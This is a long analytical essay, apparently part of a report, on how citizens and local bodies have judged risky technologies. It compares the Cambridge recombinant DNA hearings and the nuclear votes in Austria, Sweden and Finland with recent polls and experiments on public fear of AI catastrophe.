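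George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was the EK2 rule, because he thought the board's precautions would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Praise from both sides suggests that members understood the arguments and that neither side thought the process was rigged, though it doesn't prove that the board was right.

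David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, was less content. Scheffler quotes him complaining that the ordinance forbade experiments that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, acknowledged that many biologists felt "severely handicapped", but thought the lack of safe organisms was a reason to create them.

### Vellucci's part

Vellucci described the dispute in populist terms, as "the people versus the scientific world". He warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory "such as a Frankenstein". He had been provoking Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He said that a layman had to decide because Nobel laureates disagreed about the research, and that he would side with the objectors. If officials always sided with the objectors when experts disagreed, any prominent dissenter could stop any experiment.

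Yet Vellucci had found a real gap in public oversight. Before the hearings, the city manager had seen no reason for Cambridge to get involved, because nobody had raised health concerns about the laboratory. Few people attended the public meetings on its construction, and the researchers who wanted to do the experiments played a large part in writing the safety rules. Vellucci also had a personal reason to take workplace hazards seriously, because he strongly suspected that his father had died of a disease from his workplace. At the hearing, Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, supported Vellucci by describing how people had fallen ill in MIT's laboratories.

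The threat of a ban probably helped the board too, because Harvard and MIT scientists now had to persuade people they had been able to ignore. They set up stalls in the street and showed council representatives around their laboratories. Without the threat, they would have had less reason to spend hours answering questions from board members, who included a nun and an engineer.

The same rhetoric would have been a poor basis for the decision. No experiment can meet a demand for zero risk, and by Ptashne's account, a two-year ban would have stopped nearly all of the Harvard biochemistry department's experiments, including ones that nobody considered dangerous. Vellucci's rhetoric led to a technical review mainly because he didn't control the process. An appointed official chose the board, its members met for months away from the cameras, and the council had to vote on their report. If one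 or two more councillors had backed the two-year ban, the same speeches might have prevented the inquiry. A calmer mayor might also have got a review, since Ackermann and the dissenting biologists were already paying attention.

Emotion seems to have played a part in the board's work as well as in Vellucci's arguments. In *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, Waddell (1990) studied the board's experience and argued that emotional appeals play a vital role in decisions about science policy. This needn't count against the board, because a speaker who makes members imagine living next to the laboratory appeals to emotion but also reminds them who would bear the risk.

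### Was it good judgement?

The hearings have since inspired a play and become known as a model of public participation in science (LeMoult, 2026, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*). The outcome looks good. In 1982, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a Cambridge sink, an accident much like the one Vellucci had feared. It alarmed the city and embarrassed the company, but neither this incident nor any other recombinant DNA work has caused a known public health crisis. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge.

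But if the experiments were never very dangerous, no epidemic would have followed whatever the board decided, so its judgement has to be assessed on what members knew in the winter of 1976–77. They knew that experts disagreed, that the worst outcome might be irreversible and that a weakened strain could make escape less likely at modest cost. Allowing the research with that strain and close monitoring was a sensible response, and later evidence supported it. The NIH relaxed its rules so far that Harvard never opened the special laboratory, according to the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetics. However, the Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate ignored deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism.

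Cambridge offers good evidence on only one of the four tests. The demand for safeguards survived information and argument, but the demand for a ban did not. Crowded hearings can't show what most residents thought. Vellucci became mayor twice more in the 1980s, but that isn't good evidence that voters backed his 1976 position, because councillors choose Cambridge's mayor and by then he had come to support the industry and welcome the taxes it paid.

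The clearest credit came from business. Biogen's managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they noted in 1980 that in Cambridge "the battle has been fought", while the neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. By then the city's safeguards had lapsed, because a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules and the committee had lost too many members to enforce them. Biogen pointed out the repeal when it applied to open a laboratory, and the city passed revised rules in 1981.

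### An easier question than AI

The Cambridge board had advantages that a similar board on AI would lack. It was considering research in laboratories that were within a few miles of City Hall and that the city could inspect and close. Even so, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, worried about delays, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to a British government laboratory. Moving the experiments kept any organisms that escaped from them out of Cambridge's sewers, but it would not have protected the city from an organism that could spread around the world. Loss of control over AI would also endanger people far from the company that caused it.

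The board could start from a detailed federal rulebook and ask what was missing. It could also question capable scientists on both sides, who had already paused the riskiest experiments and were willing to explain their work in public. With AI, companies can withhold much of the evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

Cambridge also had more than seven months between the first hearing and the ordinance, and the moratorium kept P3 work on hold for most of that time. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI models can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, an AI board that took as long as Cambridge's would report on systems that had changed considerably since its first meeting.

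## Nuclear power votes in Austria, Sweden and Finland

Austria in 1978 and Sweden in 1980 held national referendums on nuclear power, whereas Cambridge had left its decision to a handful of residents who had months to question experts. The worst reactor accidents are rare but can force a whole region to evacuate, and specialists disagreed about how likely they were. Spent fuel also stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Finland held no referendum, but its law let a single municipality block a permanent store for spent fuel. In 2000, the council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, chose not to block one.

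### Austria: a finished plant

Austria's main parties, unions and employers agreed on nuclear power in the 1960s with little argument, and construction of the Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube, began in 1972. Bayer's history of Austria's rejection of nuclear energy, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, reports that in the early 1970s more than half of people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent.

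Opponents formed a national movement in 1976, and the government helped it grow. Ministers assumed the critics lacked information, so they arranged evening debates around the country at which experts would set out both sides. Opponents filled the halls. They accused the experts of speaking for the industry, and ordinary citizens contradicted professors in front of reporters.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Socialist with a slim majority in parliament, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. In January 1978, he turned down a proposal from his party's youth wing for a referendum, arguing that citizens could hardly decide a question that experts disputed. By June he had failed to win over the conservatives and backed a referendum himself. This didn't suit their leader, Josef Taus, who used much the same argument against him. In an Austrian radio interview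 reprinted in Hubauer's *Das Atomkraftwerk Zwentendorf*, Taus said that people couldn't have enough information about so difficult a matter and that the government was fleeing its responsibility.

Voters decided whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which parliament had passed that summer, should take effect. The ballot paper named the start-up of Zwentendorf in brackets. Taus objected that people could vote only on one power station, not on nuclear power in general. His party supported nuclear power in principle but considered the safety questions at Zwentendorf unresolved.

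The electricity industry spent 35 million schillings on brochures, posters and advertisements, and both the unions and the employers campaigned for a Yes. The opponents had far less money, but they had the Nobel laureate Konrad Lorenz and the geologist Alexander Tollmann. Tollmann said they would win easily if they had a year to inform the public. In the last two weeks, the radio's morning news carried a series of reports on nuclear energy, with speakers from both sides. The small Freedom Party recommended a No. The People's Party made no recommendation, though Taus said he would personally vote No.

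Kreisky also tied the vote to his own future. According to *1974–1978* by the House of Austrian History (hdgö), he said, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," and added that defeat would affect him. He pointed out afterwards that he had only refused to rule out resigning, according to *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

Earlier polls had shown a clear majority in favour of the plant. On 5 November, 50.47% of voters chose No, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, on a turnout of 64%. If 15,035 No voters, fewer than one in a hundred, had voted Yes instead, the plant could have opened.

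### Did Austrians vote on Kreisky or on the plant?

The margin was so small that almost anything in the campaign could have decided the result, including Kreisky's threat to resign. Many Austrians believe the threat decided it because conservatives who had nothing against the plant voted No to get rid of him. The House of Austrian History reports that members of the People's Party became particularly active against Zwentendorf once Kreisky hinted at resigning. Bayer puts more weight on conservatives who stayed at home. Most supporters of nuclear power in the People's Party had no instruction from their leaders to vote for it, and many people in conservative towns didn't vote.

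Heinz Stockinger, an anti-nuclear campaigner, argues that the threat instead reduced the No vote. In PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, he cites a survey from the summer of 1980 in which a research institute asked 1,500 Austrians how they would vote if the referendum were held again. Overall, 52.5% opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote supported it. Opponents were more likely to stay at home, and the institute said that most of those who would do so were Socialists who preferred not voting to defying their party. If they did the same in 1978, loyalty to Kreisky would have reduced the No vote.

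The survey is inconclusive. With 1,500 respondents, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, and it is above 3 points for those certain to vote, so either majority could be due to sampling error. Respondents were also describing how they might vote in 1980, when Kreisky's job did not depend on the answer. Most respondents who were certain to vote would have opened the plant, the opposite of the 1978 result. The survey does weaken the claim that Austrians rejected only their chancellor, because about half of the respondents still opposed the plant when his job was not at stake.

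Other evidence suggests that people voted on both. Socialists, people over 50 and people with less schooling mostly voted Yes, while the young, the better educated, the self-employed and supporters of the opposition mostly voted No. Hubauer notes that opponents gave the unsolved problem of storing the waste as their main reason, ahead of the immediate dangers of a power station. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, 84.4% voted No. Party loyalty may explain some of this, because Vorarlberg was conservative. But its people had also spent years fighting a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, and even the local Socialists opposed the Zwentendorf plant. In the municipality of Zwentendorf, 55.5% voted Yes, although 62.5% of the surrounding district voted No.

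Kreisky offered to resign the next day, and his party refused. In the parliamentary election of May 1979, the party won 51.02% of the vote, its best result ever, as Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998) records. By then, voters who had rejected the plant had little reason to vote against the government over it, since parliament had unanimously banned nuclear power the previous December and the Socialists kept the subject out of the campaign.

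Both large parties said they would lift the ban only after another referendum, and in the early 1980s public opinion moved towards starting the plant. The owners kept it mothballed until 1985, by which time the project had cost 14 billion schillings. The Socialists tried to arrange a second referendum in March 1985 but failed. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 ended the debate about starting the plant, and the constitution now forbids putting any nuclear plant into operation, according to the museum's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

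Austrians often describe their rejection of nuclear power as the people's achievement, but Bayer gives most of the credit to the parties, arguing that they turned the near tie of the 1978 vote into a national conviction. Müller, in *Austria*, also treats the parties as the main actors, but argues that they changed position in response to public opinion, giving up preferred policies to gain votes or office. Leaders may well have followed voters at some times and led them at others. On either account, the 1978 vote alone did not settle Austria's position.

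### Sweden: three ways to say phase-out

Thorbjörn Fälldin campaigned against nuclear power and became Sweden's prime minister in 1976, leading a coalition whose other parties supported it. The opposition Social Democrats also supported nuclear power and resisted a referendum. They agreed to one after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. This also kept the subject from dominating that September's election. When voters chose among three options on 23 March 1980, Sweden had six reactors running and six more ready or under construction.

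| Option | Main backers | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase them out as fast as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, plus energy saving, public ownership of large power plants and a tax on excess hydropower profits | 39.1% |
| 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Stop expanding and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

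Another 3.3% of voters handed in blank ballots, which count as valid in Swedish referendums.

Options 1 and 2 had nearly the same text on the front of the ballot paper. The Social Democrats agreed with the Moderates about the reactors but didn't want to campaign beside them, so they printed extra proposals on the back, including public ownership, which the Moderates could not accept. This allowed the two parties to run separate campaigns for almost the same energy policy.

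The wording of the options made the result hard to interpret. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently, so nearly 97% of voters chose an option that promised to end it, including 58% who chose one that would first double the number of running reactors. Option 2 beat option 3, the fast phase-out, by only 23,433 votes. A small shift would have put option 3 first, and its supporters could have claimed victory even though most voters still wanted to use all twelve reactors.

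A ballot with only two options, twelve reactors or a quick closure, might or might not have produced a clear win for twelve. Some people probably chose option 2 because it included public ownership or the words "phase out", and nobody knows how they would have voted if the Moderates had backed the same proposal.

The referendum was advisory. Every party in parliament had promised to follow the outcome, but the parties first had to interpret it. Parliament decided that Sweden would close its last reactor by 2010. This date appeared on none of the ballot papers and was based on an assumption that a reactor lasts about 25 years.

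Sweden had all twelve reactors running by 1985. It closed only two before the phase-out deadline, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. In February 2009, the governing parties agreed to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, which ended the phase-out policy. Owners have closed four more since, and the remaining six produce about 30% of the country's electricity. In June 2023, parliament changed its 2045 target from fully renewable to fully fossil-free electricity, which allows new reactors.

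Options 1 and 2 had tied the pace of closure to the electricity needed for jobs and welfare, so a government could keep reactors open for decades and still claim to respect the text, even though the reversal looks like a broken promise. The record on the proposals on the back of the ballot is harder to defend. Private companies kept their shares in the plants, and no government taxed hydropower profits as option 2 had proposed. Sweden ended up with something close to option 1, which fewer than one voter in five had chosen.

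### Finland: a municipality that could refuse

Finland asked the narrower question of where to put the spent fuel from its reactors. In 1994, its parliament banned the export and import of spent nuclear fuel, so the site had to be in Finland. The two companies that ran the reactors set up a third, Posiva, to find a site and build the repository.

Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, such a project needs several approvals. The government first makes a "decision in principle" that the project serves the good of society, which parliament can overturn. The government can make that decision only if the council of the host municipality agrees, and neither ministers nor parliament can override the council's veto. The developer then needs a construction licence and, once it has built the facility, an operating licence, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

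Posiva studied four municipalities in detail and chose Eurajoki, which already had two reactors on its island of Olkiluoto. The council had opposed a repository until the mid-1990s. In January 2000, it voted 20–7 in favour, and in May 2001 parliament ratified the government's decision by 159 votes to 3.

Posiva will seal the fuel in canisters of copper and cast iron, surround them with clay and bury them more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock. The company estimates that the fuel will be roughly as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from after about 100,000 years, according to tv3.lt's *Suomija ruošiasi tam, ko dar nepadarė nė viena pasaulio šalis*. Researchers disagree about how well the canisters will hold, and some think the iron could crack, according to Svenska Yle's *Posiva ansöker om tillstånd att ta i bruk slutförvaringen av använt kärnbränsle*.

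The Finnish government granted the operating licence in October 2026, the first that any country has issued for a spent fuel repository. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes and runs to the end of 2070, according to Interfax's *Posiva Oy первой в мире получила лицензию на эксплуатацию установки по захоронению*. Posiva expects to need about 100 years to bury everything, so a later government will have to decide whether to extend the licence. Burial has not begun because Posiva must first finish its tests and inspections, and it has not announced an opening date, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026).

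### Why Eurajoki agreed

The usual explanation begins with the veto. A company that can't build over local objections has to answer questions and offer something in return, and residents can listen to a proposal without worrying that their interest will count as consent. The United States tried a weaker veto, which Congress could override. Nevada's governor vetoed a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, Congress overrode him within months, and the state fought the project until the Obama administration abandoned it.

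Separate stages also made agreement easier, because the 2001 decision in principle didn't allow Posiva to bury anything. It required the company to confirm its surface studies at the depth of the future repository, so Posiva dug a research tunnel there between 2004 and 2012. The nuclear safety authority, STUK, supervised the digging and had to give its opinion before each licence. Finns have tended to trust STUK, which gains nothing from selling electricity. However, the council could veto only the decision in principle, not the later licences.

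Eurajoki also gained money. Finnish law allows municipalities to tax nuclear facilities at a higher rate than most other property. In 1999, Posiva agreed to lease Vuojoki manor, which the municipality had used as an old people's home, and to lend the municipality the money for a new home.

Critics think dependence on the industry explains the vote better than any of the safeguards. The British social scientist Andrew Blowers has argued that nuclear waste ends up in "peripheral communities", remote places with little political influence that rely on a plant for jobs. The four Finnish candidate municipalities offer a rough test of this argument. All had the same veto, stages and regulator, yet surveys in the 1990s found majority support only in Eurajoki and Loviisa, the two that already had reactors. Zwentendorf's Yes vote also fits the pattern.

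Besides depending on a reactor, people who live beside one may know more about it and fear it less. They also live beside its waste. Spent fuel was already stored in pools at Olkiluoto, so residents could reasonably prefer burying it in bedrock to keeping it in a building on the surface. People in Kuhmo, hundreds of kilometres from any reactor, would have been accepting a new danger. The critics are probably right about why Eurajoki agreed and other places were reluctant, but the veto and the stages better explain why the agreement has lasted for a quarter of a century, through several changes of government.

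### What the voters were weighing

Austrians judged one finished plant, Zwentendorf, along with the government that wanted to open it. Swedes chose among timetables for phasing out nuclear power, and councillors in Eurajoki, Finland, considered a site for nuclear waste. None of these decisions measured how much nuclear risk people would accept in general, since an Austrian who supported nuclear power could still vote against Zwentendorf, and even Finns opposed to it could want the waste stored underground.

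Austrian opinion on the plant was also unsteady, moving from a clear majority in favour to an even split, then back towards support, and finally to firm rejection after Chernobyl. Voters therefore did poorly on the test of holding a lasting view. But they had reason to waver, because the parties they looked to for guidance were also changing position and the government had invited the experts they met. Finland, by contrast, had a regulator that both sides could consult and that gave the same kind of opinion whichever party was in office.

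Concern about nuclear waste shows that voters don't always ignore distant dangers. At a discount rate of only 1% a year, a harm 1,000 years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same harm today, so anyone who applied that rate consistently would give most of the waste problem almost no weight. Yet Austrian opponents of nuclear power ranked waste as their top concern. Some may have had a nearer worry, because nobody could say where the first truckload would go, and the governor of Lower Austria had refused to accept it in the Waldviertel, a region in the north of his province.

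Sweden's promise to close its reactors had a deadline thirty years away, and eight parliamentary elections passed before the government dropped the promise in 2009. No cabinet had to close the last reactor itself. This kind of delay made Jacobs and Matthews' respondents doubt that later politicians would keep to a policy. Finland divided its decision into steps that each government could complete while in office.

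Austria's decision not to start its reactor was the easiest of the three to revisit. The owners could keep the idle reactor in storage for years while the country argued about it, whereas running it would have produced waste that remained even if a second referendum closed the plant. Holding back an AI system can also keep both options open, provided that nobody else builds an equivalent in the meantime. A local veto like Finland's is harder to apply to AI. American towns voted on data centres in November 2026, but a company that one town turns away can train the same model elsewhere, as Walter Gilbert did when he took his experiments from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to Britain.

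## What the public believes about AI catastrophe, and how firmly

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, but few name AI when asked which issues matter most. Austrian opinion on nuclear power looked clear in early polls but then changed several times, so one lopsided survey is weak evidence of a lasting view. Of the many surveys on AI, the most useful questioned the same people twice or made them choose between competing goals.

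### What the polls found

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The widely reported figure of 63% is the sum of these three answers, and it appeared in headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Headlines could instead have given 37% by counting only the first two answers.

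Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026) reported that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk and that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. About half of adults in each country thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause in its development to reduce the risks. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

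Other pollsters asked related questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers how concerned Americans are about AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the pace of development. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked voters whether companies should build superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.

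Two polls from before September provide a comparison. NBC News asked voters for their general view of AI, and Fortune (2026) noted that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse ratings in that survey. The magazine The Argument asked directly about extinction, and Jain (2026) discussed the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Pollster | Date (2026) and American sample | Subject of the question | Result |
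|---|---|---|---|
| Politico / Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
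| AP-NORC | Published in October, adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March, 1,000 registered voters | General view of AI | 46% negative, 26% positive |

### How wording inflates concern

Between 17% and 73% of Americans appear to fear an AI catastrophe, depending on the question and on which answers one combines. The figures differ partly because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably be somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That person would be among Quinnipiac's 73% but would not call extinction likely.

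Statements that people can only accept or reject produce even larger majorities, because some respondents agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. Close to 60% of each group agreed. If a fifth of respondents agree with whatever they hear and the rest split evenly, either statement will get 60% support.

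In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a poll from that July in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. They could do so without giving up any other priority. But people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown can't fully explain the result, because only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Americans also don't agree with every criticism of AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that people shouldn't cross, but only 39.7%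 agreed that it would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't.

Examples in a survey question can influence the answers. For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". Its examples included nuclear weapons and blackmail, and 63% answered yes. That matches Politico's figure, but someone who thinks AI could help a criminal build a weapon doesn't necessarily think it will destroy humanity.

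Lists have a similar effect, because respondents can worry about every item without having to choose between them. When Reuters and Ipsos surveyed more than 4,400 Americans in August 2025, 77% were concerned about political chaos, 71% about permanent job losses and 61% about electricity use, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important.

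People talk less about extinction when they aren't given a list of risks. In March and April 2026, 1,087 adults answered open questions aloud for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few said, without prompting, that even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year, while 56% were concerned about losing one within a year because of AI. These answers can't both be sound estimates of risk, because losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. Mentioning AI evidently added some worry. The firm also got very different results when it asked about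 optimism in two ways. It found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, but 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about its "future development".

Many people also choose a neutral answer or admit ignorance when surveys allow it. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), 54% of Americans said they didn't know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represent their interests. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

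Questions that force a choice avoid most of these problems, and they still show majorities for caution. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Random or automatic answers would be unlikely to produce this consistent ranking of standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

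Pollsters who weren't campaigning on the issue found much the same. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans favoured slowing AI but not stopping it. Voters therefore pass the first test on safeguards, because a majority still favours caution when the wording changes. Their views on how likely a catastrophe is are too indefinite for a pollster to measure to within a few points.

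### Few voters put AI first

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two top issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity apparently made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

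Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The ranking was published alongside surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, so it predates the AI companies' warnings in September 2026. The Argument's figure also predates those warnings. The November exit polls provide later evidence of what moved votes.

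One explanation is that people don't mean their answers literally. If 17% of adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity soon, most of them would probably care about little else. They may be choosing the strongest option available to express alarm, or thinking of the distant future.

People may also see no way to act on the belief. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up the film *The Terminator*, but his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

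Most voters did not think either party was better at handling AI. When NBC News asked in March which party handles it better, 20% said the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither, while 24% said the two were about the same, according to The Greek Courier (2026). In the same survey, 57% thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In October, AP-NORC still found that few Americans gave either party an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue.

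This could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. On that view, voters will care about AI once it affects them. That might be too late for loss of control, though it would be soon enough for job losses, which build up over months or years.

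### What experiments add

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded.

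Among the 89 people matched across both polls, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median overstates the change, since 61% gave the same answer both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who moved most were the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

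People who attend a lecture with that title are not typical of the public. Their estimates were already ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was also no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The event shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates a lot, but not whether they learned something or deferred to a confident speaker. A second guest who disagreed with Soares might have reversed the change.

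In a much larger experiment on what people want from AI regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose between two invented proposals. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

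People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%), a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. That split is much narrower than the majorities in most polls, as one would expect when a proposal offers something else that people value. Neither the workplace nor policing raises the question of extinction, so the experiment measures a general preference for safety more than a judgement about catastrophe.

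Some critics of extinction warnings worry that they distract people from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They published their analysis plans in advance, then showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. The warnings therefore did not distract individual readers, though they could still distract legislators, who have limited time. The experiments also show that headlines alone can raise fear of a catastrophe, which matters when interpreting the September polls.

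### Sound judgement or repetition?

Public First surveyed people while current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the same period, after a week of such warnings. Most respondents had no independent way to check what they heard. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* therefore cautions against treating majority opinion on extinction as a good guide to the actual risk.

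But the fear predates those warnings. YouGov found in 2025 that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Voters were also not simply following their parties, contrary to what Achen and Bartels' account of politics would suggest. President Trump rejected a slowdown, but about 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. More of them supported a pause (44%) than opposed one (40%). During the 2024 campaign, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found less partisan division over which candidate would regulate AI better than over immigration, inflation or the economy.

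People without technical knowledge can still reason well about whom to believe. A company that calls its own product dangerous is speaking against its apparent interest, which normally makes a statement more credible, but it could also be advertising the product's power. About half of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many people believed the warnings without trusting the executives who gave them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, which counts against the idea that ignorance explains the support.

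Relying on informed people is also how most people know that smoking causes cancer. This works if those people are reliable and reached their conclusions separately. AI warnings are less independent, because many come from a few companies whose staff share much of the same unpublished evidence. Agreement among five AI executives therefore gives a voter less evidence than agreement among five people who reached their views separately.

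Better evidence could show how much of the public's view is judgement, and the easiest thing to measure is whether people's answers stay stable over time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, in February–March and June–July 2026, that included 1,241 of the same adults. Their answers about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The correlation was about the same, 0.66, for a question about their own behaviour, how often they used AI. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65% to 68%. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a real shift.

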